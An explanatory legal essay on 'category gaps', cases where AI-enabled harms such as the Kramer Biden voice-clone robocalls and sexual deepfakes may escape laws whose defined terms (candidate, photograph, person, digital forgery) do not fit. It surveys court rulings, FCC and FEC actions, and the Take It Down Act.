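# Legal definitions that AI harms escape: candidate, person, publisher, product and device

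## How a definition decides who is liable

Many laws apply only to certain kinds of person, thing or act. Election statutes regulate candidates, defamation law (the law of damaging false statements) concerns people who publish, product liability covers products, and medical regulators supervise devices. Legislators and judges settled most of these terms before generative AI, the software that produces text, images, audio and video on request. Such software can create a category gap, where it causes the kind of harm a law exists to prevent but the law does not apply because the software, its maker or its output fits none of the law's defined terms. People who want new AI statutes often point to these gaps. Decisions by courts and regulators are the evidence for whether the gaps are common or whether AI harms mostly go without a remedy for other reasons.

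### Elements

Every crime and civil wrong has elements, which are the facts that a prosecutor or claimant must prove. A court cannot hold anyone guilty or liable without proof of every element. A crime generally combines a bad act with a blameworthy state of mind, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Construction in the Criminal Law Context* (2025), a guide for members of the US Congress. The state of mind can range from purpose through knowledge and recklessness to negligence, and where Congress has not specified one, courts generally require at least knowledge.

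A tort, meaning a civil wrong for which the injured person can sue, has elements too. In negligence, the claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, broke it and so caused damage. Courts sometimes change the elements. According to Crootof and Ard's *Structuring Techlaw* (2021), claimants in early tort cases mainly had to prove causation, but courts began to require proof of carelessness too after industrial machinery led to a surge in injury claims.

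A claimant must prove every element of a claim, so a defendant can win by defeating any one of them. The defendant can often try this at the start of the case, by arguing that what the claimant alleges would break no law even if it were all true. If the judge agrees, the case ends before anyone hears evidence of harm.

An invented statute makes it an offence for a person to publish a photograph of another without consent, knowing that it will cause serious distress. A man describes his neighbour to an image generator until it produces a realistic picture of her drunk at a party that never took place, then posts it under his own name. He is a person, he published the picture without her consent, his messages show that he knew how she would feel, and she is distraught. The remaining question is whether the picture is a "photograph of another". If a photograph is a picture that a camera makes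 by recording light, this is not one, and it is arguably not "of another" either, since it records no moment of her life. A judge who accepts that meaning must dismiss the charge, regardless of how much she has suffered.

A small change to the facts or the statute could change the result. If an automated account had generated and posted the picture with no human choosing it, it would also be unclear whether there was "a person who publishes". If the legislature had defined "photograph" to include any image a reasonable viewer would take for one, the man would be guilty on the same facts.

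### Why judges do not simply stretch the word

The closest real case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *McBoyle v. United States* (1931). McBoyle had transported an airplane from Illinois to Oklahoma knowing that it was stolen, and a trial court sentenced him to three years in prison and a $2,000 fine under a 1919 Act against moving stolen motor vehicles between states. The Act defined "motor vehicle" as cars, trucks, motorcycles and "any other self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails". An appeals court upheld the conviction because an airplane propels itself, carries people and freight, and so serves the same general purpose as a truck. The Supreme Court accepted that the airplane was stolen but reversed the conviction. Justice Holmes wrote that "vehicle" in everyday speech brings to mind something that moves on land, and that everything else on the Act's list ran on the ground.

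Holmes relied partly on fair notice, the principle that people should be able to learn from a law's ordinary words what it forbids. He conceded that few thieves read statutes before stealing, but thought the law should be clear to the public anyway. He also refused to extend the Act "simply because it may seem to us that a similar policy applies", or on a guess that Congress would have used broader words if it had thought of airplanes. That refusal reflects the separation of powers, under which legislatures, not judges, create crimes.

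Both ideas support the rule of lenity, under which a court resolves real doubt about a criminal statute's meaning in favour of the accused. Harawa, in *Reviving lenity* (2025), traces the rule's classic American statement to *United States v. Wiltberger* (1820). The statute in that case punished killings on the "high seas", but the killing took place aboard an American ship on a river in China. Chief Justice Marshall acknowledged that the government had a strong argument about what Congress must have wanted, but held that a river is not the high seas.

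Courts still decide cases on the meaning of a single term. In *Garland v. Cargill* (2024), summarised by the Congressional Research Service, the Supreme Court considered bump stocks, accessories that let a semiautomatic rifle mimic the fire of a machine gun. Federal law defines a machine gun as a weapon that fires more than one shot automatically "by a single function of the trigger". A shooter with a bump stock must also keep pushing the rifle forward, so the Court held that bump stocks fell outside the definition and that the federal firearms agency could not add them by regulation. In *Thompson v. United States* (2025), a man who had borrowed $219,000 told a federal agency that he had borrowed $110,000, the amount of one of his loans. The statute punished "false" statements, and the Court held that it did not cover statements that were misleading but not false.

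Lenity protects defendants less reliably than its history suggests. Shadgett (2022), in *Unified Approach to Lenity*, describes modern practice as a rigid two-step test, in which a judge first asks in the abstract whether the statute is ambiguous and applies lenity only if it is. Judges disagree about how much ambiguity is enough. According to Harawa, every federal appeals court has at some times required reasonable doubt about the meaning and at others "grievous" ambiguity, a phrase from a 1974 case that the Supreme Court has never explained. Justice Gorsuch treats lenity as a constitutional safeguard, while Justice Kavanaugh thinks it should rarely if ever matter. *The Future of Criminal Statutory Interpretation* interprets a 5–4 sentencing decision from 2025 as a move towards Gorsuch's position.

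Criminal courts don't always choose the narrow reading, either. In *Delligatti v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court held that a person can "use" physical force by doing nothing, as when parents let a child starve, because the harm would not have happened but for their choice. The man with the fake picture therefore has a good argument but could still lose. A judge might find that ordinary speakers call any photorealistic picture a photograph, which would leave no doubt for lenity to resolve.

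### Where courts read by purpose

Civil courts have more leeway, especially in the common law, which judges have built up case by case. Crootof and Ard note that American courts can weigh practical outcomes more freely there than when they apply a statute. Bennett Moses (2007) gives older examples in *Recurring Dilemmas*. One evidence rule admitted business records without their author's testimony only if they were original entries. A constantly updated computer file could not meet that test, and many courts changed the rule to admit the printouts. Another rule barred holders of certain rights to cross land from transferring them. This hampered railroads, and courts made an exception for commercial uses.

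A court went further in a shipwreck case. A salvage company had found the steamship *Central America* about a mile and a half down, too deep for the divers who would normally take possession of a wreck, so it sent a robot. The court accepted this as "telepossession", according to Robohub's *American law needs a reboot when it comes to robots* (2016), which draws on a study by the law professor Ryan Calo. The court asked whether the company had located the wreck, had live images of it, had a robot nearby that could handle objects, and intended to exercise control. The purpose of the old requirement was to show real control, which the salvors had done, and no defendant faced prison for failing to foresee the new reading.

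Courts can apply some civil statutes, but not all, to products that seem to fall outside their wording. Aereo designed a television service around what it saw as a loophole in copyright law, and in 2014 the Supreme Court held it liable anyway. The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, by contrast, failed because of its wording. It was meant to compensate copyright owners for digital home copying, but its drafters had tape in mind and excluded recordings on computer hard drives. MP3 players copied music from those drives, so the Act didn't cover them.

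Scholars disagree about how much weight to give such failures. Crootof and Ard hold that most existing law applies to most new technology most of the time, and that the dramatic exceptions get the attention. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) goes further, arguing that the general tools of the common law already suffice, and that statutes written for one technology turn out brittle and tend to protect established firms. That argument is strongest for torts such as negligence. It is weaker where the only relevant law is a statute with a closed list, and it does not help prosecutors, because federal courts do not create new crimes.

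### Three ways to write a definition

A category-based definition limits a law to listed kinds of person, thing or act, such as "photograph" or "motor vehicle". A capability-based definition covers anything that can do a stated thing, such as any software that can produce a realistic picture of an identifiable person. An outcome-based definition covers anyone who causes a stated harm or effect by any means, such as anyone who knowingly causes serious distress by making a false event look real.

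Bennett Moses illustrates the same range with an example from road safety. A legislature could require every car to have anti-lock brakes. It could instead require every car to stop within a set distance on a wet road and let engineers choose the method. Or it could enact the goal behind both rules and order everyone to act to preserve human life. The first rule excludes a better brake that works differently. The stopping-distance rule would still exclude an imaginary car that stops slowly but bounces harmlessly off whatever it hits. The order to preserve life excludes nothing, and she calls it ridiculous, because it doesn't rank preserving life against other goals and no manufacturer would know what to change.

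She calls a law under-inclusive if it misses cases it was meant to cover, and over-inclusive if it covers cases it was not meant to. Suppose a town bans vehicles from a park to keep it quiet and clean. The ban covers a silent, harmless bubble car and may miss a noisy hover car that flies over the grass. A category gap is under-inclusion caused by the meaning of a defined term.

Broader definitions can also fail, because courts may not apply them as widely as they are worded. The US statute on chemical weapons covers any chemical that can cause permanent harm, unless the user has a peaceful purpose, so it defines a weapon almost entirely by what it can do. Prosecutors applied it to a woman who had put caustic substances on things that her husband's lover was likely to touch. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court read the statute narrowly, objecting that the government's version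 would create a "massive federal anti-poisoning regime". Finding the right category is also hard, as the law professors Bryan Casey and Mark Lemley have argued about the word "robot".

The choice of definition overlaps with an older debate about rules and standards. A rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, specifies in advance what the law requires. A standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, leaves a court to decide afterwards what was required. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow 1992) analyses the choice in terms of cost. Rules usually cost more to write, but standards cost more to use, because people must work out what is expected of them and a court must then apply the standard to their conduct. People are also more likely to follow a rule if they can easily find out what it requires. A rule should therefore be worth the cost of writing where the same conduct recurs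 thousands of times, while a standard should suit conduct that is rare or new. An AI harm can go from new to common in a couple of years, faster than many legislatures revise a statute.

Kaplow also distinguished when a law's content is decided from how detailed it is. Category-based definitions tend to work as rules and outcome-based ones as standards, but a legislature can write a capability-based definition as a precise rule that includes a number.

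Bennett Moses thinks drafters can only partly avoid the problem by being technology-neutral, which means choosing words that apply whatever tool was used. She sorts the legal trouble that follows a new technology into four kinds: a need for special laws, uncertainty about how existing law applies, over- or under-inclusion, and obsolescence, where the reason for a rule has disappeared. Drafters can settle the doubtful cases they think of, such as whether a bicycle is a vehicle, but not those that nobody has imagined, so she looks to courts, agencies and law reform bodies to keep the law up to date.

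Legislators also sometimes choose narrow wording deliberately, to make a law clear or to win a majority vote. As Holmes pointed out, airplanes were familiar in 1919, when Congress passed the statute at issue in *McBoyle*, so the gap did not come from a new invention.

### Six ways a case can end

When someone uses AI to cause a harm that a law seems to target, the matter can end in six ways. The neighbour's case can illustrate all of them.

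1. **Category gap.** The court holds that the picture is not a "photograph", or that an automated account is not a "person".
2. **Another element fails.** The terms fit, but the prosecutor cannot prove that the man knew the picture would cause distress. In a civil suit, the missing element might be fault or damage.
3. **Immunity.** The neighbour sues the website that hosts the picture, and the site relies on Section 230, the US statute that bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of content that someone else provided.
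4. **The law falls.** A court strikes the statute down or suspends it, perhaps because it restricts too much protected speech.
5. **No enforcement.** The statute covers the picture, but the police cannot trace the man or the prosecutor has other priorities.
6. **Caught.** The court convicts him or orders him to pay.

Only a category gap supports the claim that AI harms escape liability because legal definitions do not fit them. The neighbour has no remedy in any of the first five cases, so they are easy to confuse, but a better definition of "photograph" would help her in only one. It would not help if the poster could not be traced or the statute was unconstitutional.

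A defined term such as "photograph" is also a legal element, so a category gap is easy to confuse with the failure of another element. A category gap depends on what kind of person, thing or act is before the court. The other elements concern what the defendant knew, how carefully he behaved, what he caused and what the victim lost. If a court dismisses a case both because a definition was not met and for an independent reason, the definition did not decide the case, because the defendant would have won anyway.

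A party's claim that the law has a gap is weak evidence that it does. Crootof and Ard observe that people often have an incentive to describe something new as outside existing law, some to escape regulation and others to win new rules. A judge's ruling that a term does not fit is much stronger evidence. A settlement is weak evidence either way, but if it follows a ruling that let the claim proceed, the definition had at least not stopped the case by then.

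## Election law: who counts as a candidate, and who can be charged

The political consultant Steve Kramer arranged a set of robocalls in January 2024 and publicly admitted responsibility about a month later. State prosecutors, a federal regulator and a group of private plaintiffs applied eight legal provisions to the calls. Since Kramer had admitted his role, the proceedings were mainly about what the laws meant and what he had intended, and they had very different outcomes.

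### The robocalls

On the evening of January 21, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, likely Democratic voters began receiving a recorded message in what sounded like President Joe Biden's voice. It told them to "save your vote for the November election" and warned that voting on Tuesday would only help Republicans elect Donald Trump. Voting in a primary does not stop anyone from voting in November. The message never gave Biden's name, but it included one of his catchphrases, "What a bunch of malarkey."

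The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telephone networks, traced the calls. According to its *Forfeiture Order* (2024), Kramer wrote the script, and an acquaintance produced the audio for $150 with voice-cloning software from Eleven Labs. Voice Broadcasting then placed 9,581 calls using the equipment of a related company, Life Corporation. On Kramer's instructions, the caller ID showed the number of a former state Democratic Party chair who knew nothing about the calls and was helping to run a campaign to get voters to write Biden's name on the ballot.

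At Biden's request, the Democratic National Committee had taken away New Hampshire's traditional early place in the primary calendar, and it threatened not to seat the state's delegates at the national convention. The state held its primary in January anyway. Biden did not campaign there or put his name on the ballot, so his supporters organized a write-in campaign, and he won.

### The criminal trial

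In May 2024 the state charged Kramer under two statutes, which the New Hampshire Department of Justice quotes in *Steven Kramer Charged with Voter Suppression Over AI-Generated President Biden Robocalls* (2024). The impersonation statute makes it a misdemeanour to place a telephone call and falsely represent oneself in it "as a candidate for office". The voter suppression statute makes it a felony to knowingly try to prevent or deter another person from voting by means of "fraudulent, deceptive, misleading, or spurious grounds or information". Prosecutors brought 13 counts of each, one pair for each voter they had identified. By the trial in June 2025 there were 11 counts of each, and the courts had combined the cases from several counties, according to NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty*. Each felony carried up to seven years in prison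 and each misdemeanour up to one.

Kramer's lawyer argued that his client had not impersonated a candidate, because the message did not name Biden and Biden was not a declared candidate in the primary. He also said that the message did not tell anyone not to vote, and that Kramer did not consider the primary a real election "because it wasn't" (Ramer, 2025, *Consultant behind AI-generated robocalls mimicking Biden goes on trial in New Hampshire*). On this view, the primary was a straw poll that the national party had refused to approve.

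The argument about "candidate" is a clear example of a claimed category gap, but it is weaker than it first appears. The statute refers to a candidate for office and does not require the candidate's name to be printed on a particular ballot. Biden was then seeking re-election. Thousands of people could vote for him, and enough did for him to win. The lack of a name also matters little, since an impersonator can make clear who he is pretending to be by voice and manner alone. Still, if a judge had found real doubt about the meaning of "candidate", the rule of lenity would have given the defence an argument.

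This dispute also had little to do with AI. Biden's unusual status came from a quarrel over the party calendar, and a human impressionist reading the same script would have raised the same question about whether Biden was a candidate. The technology matters more to the requirement that a person represent "himself or herself" as the candidate, because Kramer neither spoke on the recording nor dialled the numbers. Prosecutors therefore alleged that he was legally accountable for what others had done for him, as they would have had to if he had hired an actor.

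The voter suppression offence does not use the word "candidate". On that charge, the defence relied on the straw-poll argument. This could be an argument about definition, that no "voting" took place within the meaning of the statute, or about Kramer's state of mind, that he did not believe he was keeping anyone from a real vote. Judge Elizabeth Leonard let the jury hear evidence about the party's decision because it was relevant to Kramer's motive and intent. She also accepted as fact that the state had held its presidential primary as the law defines it, but left jurors free to disagree.

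The evidence about his intent was mixed. Kramer testified that he had wanted to warn the public about AI, and called the robocall "my one good deed this year". According to Newsday's *Consultant on trial for AI-generated robocalls mimicking Biden*, the former party chair, Kathy Sullivan, told the jury that he later phoned her and said he had used her number because he knew she would contact the police and the media, but she did not believe him. Prosecutors pointed out that he had paid for the recording through his father's account and invented a client when he emailed one of the companies involved. He came forward only after the man who made the recording had named him.

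The jury acquitted Kramer on all 22 counts. Ramer (2025), in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*, wrote that jurors "apparently agreed" with the defence, but this is an inference, because juries do not give reasons. The argument about "candidate" could explain at most the 11 misdemeanour acquittals. On the felonies, jurors may have thought that the primary was not a real election, that the message did not discourage voting, or that Kramer did not mean it to. They may also have sympathised with him. Prosecutors cannot appeal an acquittal, so no higher court will use this case to decide what "candidate" means. The trial is therefore poor evidence that a definition let Kramer escape, although people may well cite it as such.

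### The telephone rules

The FCC's case against Kramer rested on the Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009, which forbids "any person" to cause a caller ID service to transmit misleading or inaccurate information with intent to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value. The case did not depend on whether Biden was a candidate or on what the recording said. Kramer had chosen Sullivan's number himself and told Voice Broadcasting to use it. To show intent to defraud, the FCC had to find that he knowingly made false statements about something important in order to deceive people, but not that anyone had believed the statements.

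The FCC checked 3,000 of the calls and set a base penalty of $1,000 for each. It then doubled the total to $6 million because the conduct was deliberate, harmful and egregious. The cloned voice helped prove intent and justify the size of the penalty, but Kramer would have broken the same Act if he had used a recording of his own voice with Sullivan's number. He did not contest the proposed fine before the FCC, so no one challenged the agency's reading of the Act. He told the Associated Press during his trial that he would not pay.

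Lingo Telecom, the company that carried some of the calls onto the telephone network, faced a different rule. US voice providers must attach a digital signature to calls that shows other providers how far to trust the caller ID. The highest of three grades, an "A", means the provider knows its customer and has verified the customer's link with the number displayed. Lingo gave an "A" to 3,978 of the calls. It had relied on a certification from Life Corporation, its customer for 16 years, and had not checked for itself whether the ultimate caller could use Sullivan's number, according to the FCC's *In the Matter of Lingo Telecom, LLC* (2024). The FCC proposed a $2 million penalty, and Lingo settled for $1 million in August 2024, admitting only the basic facts.

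Lingo was clearly a voice provider, but how much checking counts as verification was in dispute. Simington (2024), in *Statement of Commissioner Nathan Simington*, objected that the FCC had never required more than Lingo had done and was creating a new standard through a penalty, though he voted with the majority. His objection resembles Holmes's point about fair notice in *McBoyle*, although Lingo faced a fine rather than a prison sentence. Because Lingo settled, no court ruled on the objection.

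Inside Global Tech's *FCC Fines Political Consultant $6 Million for AI-Based Deepfake Robocalls* (2024) points out that the FCC did not allege that Kramer or Lingo violated the main federal robocall statute, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA). The Act generally requires the recipient's consent before a call that uses an "artificial or prerecorded voice", but it does not define those words. Eighteen days after the Biden calls, the FCC released *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), a ruling that AI-generated voices are "artificial" because no person is speaking the words. The agency noted that a federal appeals court had already described the term similarly, and that no commenter on the proposal opposed its conclusion.

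The TCPA already covered Kramer's calls before the FCC's ruling. He had sent Voice Broadcasting a finished audio file, so the message was "prerecorded" whether or not it was also "artificial", and the Act requires only one of the two. The FCC had used the Act to fine two men $5,134,000 over robocalls meant to suppress votes in 2020, as Commissioner Geoffrey Starks mentioned in a statement attached to the ruling. The ruling matters more for software that generates its side of a conversation during the call, because nobody has recorded those sentences in advance. A company might argue that such software is equivalent to a live agent, but the FCC expressly rejected an exception of that kind.

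An old word covered a new technology with little difficulty because Congress had described a feature of the call rather than listing machines. A closed list such as "tape recording" would have caused the same problem the Audio Home Recording Act had with computer hard drives.

### The voters' lawsuit

In March 2024 the League of Women Voters, its New Hampshire branch and three voters who had received the call sued Kramer, Lingo, Voice Broadcasting and Life Corporation. They relied on the TCPA, the federal Voting Rights Act and two New Hampshire statutes on political messages. Kramer never appeared in the case, and Lingo left it by agreement in March 2025. Voice Broadcasting and Life Corporation accepted a consent judgment that the court approved on May 29, according to the League of Women Voters' *Federal Court Approves a Consent Agreement To Protect Citizens* (2025).

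In the US District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025), a magistrate judge recommended judgment against Kramer on all four claims. She explained that his acquittal did not prevent this because the civil claims arose under different statutes and needed proof only on the balance of probabilities. The Center Square reported that Judge Steven McAuliffe accepted her recommendations. The court awarded each voter $500 under the TCPA and $2,000 under the two state laws, then tripled the total to $7,500 because Kramer had acted knowingly. It also permanently barred him from running, anywhere in the country, deceptive and coercive robocall campaigns about elections.

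Section 11(b) of the Voting Rights Act forbids anyone to "intimidate, threaten, or coerce" a person for voting, or to attempt it. All three voters realised that the call was fake and voted, but an attempt is enough. It is less clear that the message was an attempt at intimidation, because it contained no open threat and mainly misled people about what their vote was worth. When Voice Broadcasting and Life Corporation asked the court to dismiss the claim, the court held that the call could plausibly be an attempt to intimidate or coerce. That ruling is better evidence of what the statute means than the final judgment, because the two companies had argued the other side. The court assumed without deciding that private plaintiffs can sue under section 11(b), a point on which American courts disagree.

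One of the state laws prohibits knowingly misrepresenting the origin of a call that supports or opposes a party, measure or person at an election, or that contains "any information about any candidate or party". The Biden recording mentioned Democrats, Republicans and Trump, so under that wording it would not matter whether Biden was a candidate. The same legislature wrote this law and the impersonation offence, both of which cover deception by telephone, but only the impersonation offence, which is criminal, required the caller to pose as a candidate.

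Kramer's default limits what the judgment can prove. A court treats a defendant who does not appear as having conceded the facts in the complaint, though it still checks whether those facts would break the law. Nobody argued on Kramer's behalf that a legal term did not apply.

| Proceeding and law | Term the law needed | Did the term hold? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| State prosecution: candidate impersonation | "Candidate for office" | Disputed; the jury gave no reasons | Acquittal on 11 counts |
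| State prosecution: voter suppression | "Voting", with a knowing attempt to deter it | Disputed; the jury gave no reasons | Acquittal on 11 counts |
| FCC against Kramer: Truth in Caller ID Act | "Any person"; misleading caller ID information | Yes, uncontested | $6 million penalty, which he said he would not pay |
| FCC against Lingo: call-signing rule | Verified link between customer and number | No final ruling | $1 million settlement |
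| Civil suit: Voting Rights Act | "Intimidate, threaten, or coerce" | Yes, first against opposition and then by default | Judgment for plaintiffs |
| Civil suit: TCPA | "Artificial or prerecorded voice" | Yes, by default against Kramer | Judgment for plaintiffs |
| Civil suit: state disclosure law | "Prerecorded political message" | Yes, by default | Judgment for plaintiffs |
| Civil suit: state law on a call's origin | Information about "any candidate or party" | Yes, by default | Judgment for plaintiffs |

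Six of the eight provisions apply only to telephone calls or their caller ID. FCC Chairwoman Jessica Rosenworcel said that the agency had a role because the scheme "involved a phone call". If Kramer had posted the same audio on social media, only the voter suppression statute and the Voting Rights Act would have remained. Those two would probably not have covered a fake that made Biden look foolish but didn't mislead anyone about voting.

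### The federal ban on speaking for another candidate

Federal campaign law has a provision on impersonation that is not limited to telephones. Section 30124 of title 52 of the US Code, which the Federal Election Commission (FEC) enforces, prohibits "fraudulent misrepresentation of campaign authority" and has two parts.

Part (a) prohibits candidates for federal office, and their employees and agents, from fraudulently misrepresenting themselves, or an organisation they control, as speaking, writing or acting for another candidate or party on a matter that damages that candidate or party. Part (b) applies to any person, but it prohibits such misrepresentation only "for the purpose of soliciting contributions or donations". Each part also prohibits knowingly joining a scheme to break it, but in part (a) this applies only to candidates and their employees and agents.

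Kramer's calls would have been hard to fit into either part. He was not a candidate. He had worked for Dean Phillips, who was challenging Biden for the Democratic nomination, so someone might have argued that he was a candidate's agent. But the Phillips campaign denied any involvement, and Kramer said it had known nothing of his plan. The message did not ask for money, which rules out part (b).

The gap is clearest with an outside group, one that spends money on elections without working for a candidate. Suppose such a group wants to defeat a senator. A week before the vote, it posts a video in which a convincing copy of the senator announces that she is seriously ill and dropping out. The group's staff write to each other that the aim is to trick her supporters into staying home. The video does not ask for donations.

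Part (a) does not apply because the group is neither a candidate nor a candidate's employee or agent. Part (b) covers the group as a "person", and one can argue that the group misrepresented itself as speaking for the senator, but part (b) also requires soliciting money, which the group did not do. Even though the emails would prove intent, neither part would apply. Part (b) could apply if the fake senator also asked viewers to donate through a link. Part (a) might apply if a rival's campaign manager had posted the video, or if the rival had directed the group to make it.

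This is a category gap in the strict sense, because part (a) applies only to the kind of person it names. The result would be the same if the group had used a lookalike actress or a forged letter. AI makes such fakes cheaper to make and more convincing, so people who are not candidates may make more of them, but Congress left those people out of part (a) for reasons unrelated to software.

### What "technology neutral" settles

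In 2023 the advocacy group Public Citizen asked the FEC to make a rule confirming that section 30124 applies to deepfakes. Commissioners deadlocked in June over whether to invite comments on the group's first petition. They accepted a second petition in August and received more than 2,000 comments. On September 19, 2024, they voted not to begin making a rule and instead adopted an interpretive rule, a statement of how an agency reads existing law. The FEC's *Commission approves Notification of Disposition, Interpretive Rule on artificial intelligence* (2024) describes the statute as "technology neutral", covering fraud committed through AI, forged signatures, altered documents "or any other means".

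That reading is sound, but it answers only which tools count. *Interpretive Rule Regarding 52 U.S.C. 30124* (Broussard, Dickerson and colleagues, 2024), the draft that four of the commissioners put to the vote, says that it does not matter whether "a regulated person" uses any particular technology. The choice of tool is therefore relevant only if someone is already a regulated person. The draft also states that it does not create or remove any rights or duties. In the fake senator case, part (a) did not apply to the outside group before or after the vote. A law can be technology-neutral and still under-inclusive, because neutral wording about tools does not change which persons the law covers.

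In its comment to the FEC, Public Citizen (2023) disagreed with the narrower view of section 30124 mainly over what it means to speak "for" another candidate. It argued that a candidate who puts false words in an opponent's mouth is also speaking for that opponent. One could instead read part (a) as covering only someone who pretends to have the other campaign's authority, for instance by sending letters on its letterhead. Public Citizen applied four factors from a 2018 policy statement by Lee Goodman, a former Republican commissioner: whether the message misrepresents who is speaking, whether a disclosure corrects that impression, whether a reasonable person would believe it, and whether there was intent to deceive.

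Public Citizen illustrated the second factor with an example in which Candidate Jones posts a fake video of Candidate Smith saying that the sun goes round the earth. Disclosing that Jones paid for the video would not help viewers, who would still think they were watching Smith, but labeling it as AI-generated would. Public Citizen also distinguished deepfakes from ordinary campaign lies, which the US Constitution often protects. A candidate can answer a lie about her views by explaining them, but she can do little more against a convincing recording than deny that it is real.

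Part (a) may not cover such a clip, however, because it prohibits candidates from misrepresenting *themselves* as acting for someone else. When Jones posts the clip on his own account, he deceives people about what Smith said, but he does not obviously claim to be acting on Smith's behalf. In one of Public Citizen's own examples, Ron DeSantis's presidential campaign posted fake images in 2023 of Trump hugging Anthony Fauci, the former government infectious-disease official. No viewer would have thought that DeSantis's staff were acting for Trump. A fake audio advertisement that seemed to come from Trump's own campaign would fit the statute far better. The interpretive rule does not settle this question, because the FEC said only that it would apply the provision to specific technologies case by case.

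Public Citizen accepted that, even under its reading, part (a) does not cover outside groups and that covering them would take new legislation. The two sides were arguing about fakes that candidates make of each other.

Other federal rules cover outside groups but require less. Advertisements that campaign finance law regulates must state who is responsible for them, and this appears to apply to AI-made advertisements too, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Campaign Finance Policy* (2024). As of September 2024, those rules did not require advertisers to disclose that a video was fake. The discussion at that month's FEC meeting suggested that most commissioners thought they lacked authority to make broader rules on AI. A Senate committee had approved a bill in May 2024 to require disclaimers on certain AI-generated political advertisements,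 but that Congress ended without passing it. California and Minnesota have laws that target election deepfakes directly. These laws avoid part (a)'s restriction to candidates but have led to constitutional challenges.

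## Impersonation and fake images: laws that assume a real photograph or a real victim

The federal campaign statute does not cover most people who might make a political deepfake. Older laws on intimate images, child abuse material and stolen voices usually apply to anyone, but many were written for offenders who started with something real: an image of the victim's own body, an image of an actual child, or a voice recording that somebody owns. An image generator can produce intimate or abuse images without photographing the victim's body or a real child, and a voice clone can speak sentences that no recording contains.

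### Intimate images

American states wrote their "revenge porn" laws mainly to punish people who posted private pictures of former partners. New York's 2019 statute, for example, required that the image "was taken under circumstances" in which the person depicted reasonably expected it to stay private. A deepfake does not meet this requirement, because the victim never undressed for a camera and had no expectations about the picture. The body in it is not hers.

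In April 2023 a Long Island man received six months in jail after posting faked sexual pictures of women he had known at school. The Nassau County district attorney, Anne Donnelly, complained that New York lacked adequate criminal laws against deepfake pornography. Her office had convicted him of other offences, including stalking and promoting a sexual performance by a child. Donnelly was campaigning for a new statute, but the wording of the existing law was hard to apply to faked images, and the legislature amended it later that year to cover digitally created and altered images.

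Federal civil law has a similar problem. Since 2022, people have been able to sue under the reauthorised Violence Against Women Act when someone discloses their intimate images without consent. Whether they can sue over a deepfake is unsettled, according to *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery*, published by the National Association of Attorneys General. The Take It Down Act of 2025 supports both readings. It creates separate offences for real images and forgeries, and Congress did not amend the 2022 law to mention forgeries, so a court might infer that the older law covers only real images. But the 2025 Act also defines a forgery as a type of "intimate visual depiction", the term the 2022 law uses. The question matters to victims because the Take It Down Act does not expressly let them sue.

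### The Take It Down Act

The main federal fix is US Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025). According to the Congressional Research Service, it creates new crimes for knowingly publishing intimate images online and requires platforms to remove them.

The Act calls a fake a "digital forgery", which it defines as an intimate depiction of an identifiable person made with software, AI or other technological means, including by altering a real picture. A depiction counts only if a reasonable person viewing it as a whole would find it "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction" of the person depicted.

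Congress also addressed the problem with New York's wording. For a real image of an adult, prosecutors must show that the publisher knew or should have known that the person shown expected privacy when the image was made or obtained. For a forgery, they must show that the person did not consent to its publication. Willkie's *Congress Passes Take It Down Act* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists other conditions for images of adults, including that the image is not a matter of public concern and that publishing it was meant to cause harm or did so. For images of minors, it is enough that the publisher aimed to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse anyone.

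The reasonable-person test may exclude some harmful fakes from the definition. A man who posts a crude fake of a colleague, or a convincing one with "AI-generated" printed across it, could argue that no reasonable viewer would mistake it for a real picture. The colleague may still be humiliated. Clare McGlynn, a law professor at Durham University, told an Australian court in 2025 that the harm of sexual deepfakes comes from people sharing and viewing them, not only from viewers believing them. The test also keeps the crime from covering cartoons and obvious satire, which the US Constitution often protects.

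The first person convicted under the Act was James Strahler of Columbus, Ohio, who pleaded guilty in April 2026. He had sent women harassing messages with real and AI-generated nude images of them, according to Law360's *Ohio Man First To Be Convicted Under Anti-Revenge Porn Law* (2026). Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026) reports that he used dozens of AI platforms and more than 100 web-based models on his phone, and made over 700 images to post on a site for child sexual abuse material. A grand jury had charged him with publishing digital forgeries, two counts of cyberstalking and producing child abuse material, according to Court Watch's *The Rabbit Hole*.

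404 Media's *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* reports that Strahler was sentenced to 15 years. The Act allows at most two years for publishing a forgery of an adult, so his other crimes must account for most of the sentence. Prosecutors could have sent him to prison without the new definition, much as Long Island prosecutors did with a defendant in 2023. The Act allowed them to charge him for the fake pictures of adults as well, which will matter more when a defendant posts a forgery and commits no other crime.

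The Justice Department has also used the Act against a whole website. It announced in *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries* that it had seized the domains of a site that published fake nudes of famous women.

The removal duty helps victims who cannot find out who posted a picture. Platforms had until May 19, 2026 to give people a way to report intimate images, and they must now take down an image and known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request, the Federal Trade Commission announced when it began enforcing the rule (FTC, 2026). Each violation can bring a civil penalty of $53,088, according to the FTC's *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026). Section 230 would usually protect the same platform from a victim's lawsuit.

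This duty applies only to a "covered platform", which Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) describes as broadly covering websites, apps and services that provide a forum for content from users. In May 2026 the FTC sent warning letters to 12 "nudify" sites, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites* (2026). Some nudify sites may not clearly qualify as covered platforms. A site that gives a picture only to the customer who ordered it is hardly a forum, although the Act also covers services that regularly publish, host or make available nonconsensual intimate images. The warning letters do not settle whether such a site is covered. The Act also makes it a crime to publish or threaten to publish a forgery, but not to make one. Minnesota has gone further and banned nudification tools.

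### Wording that already fitted

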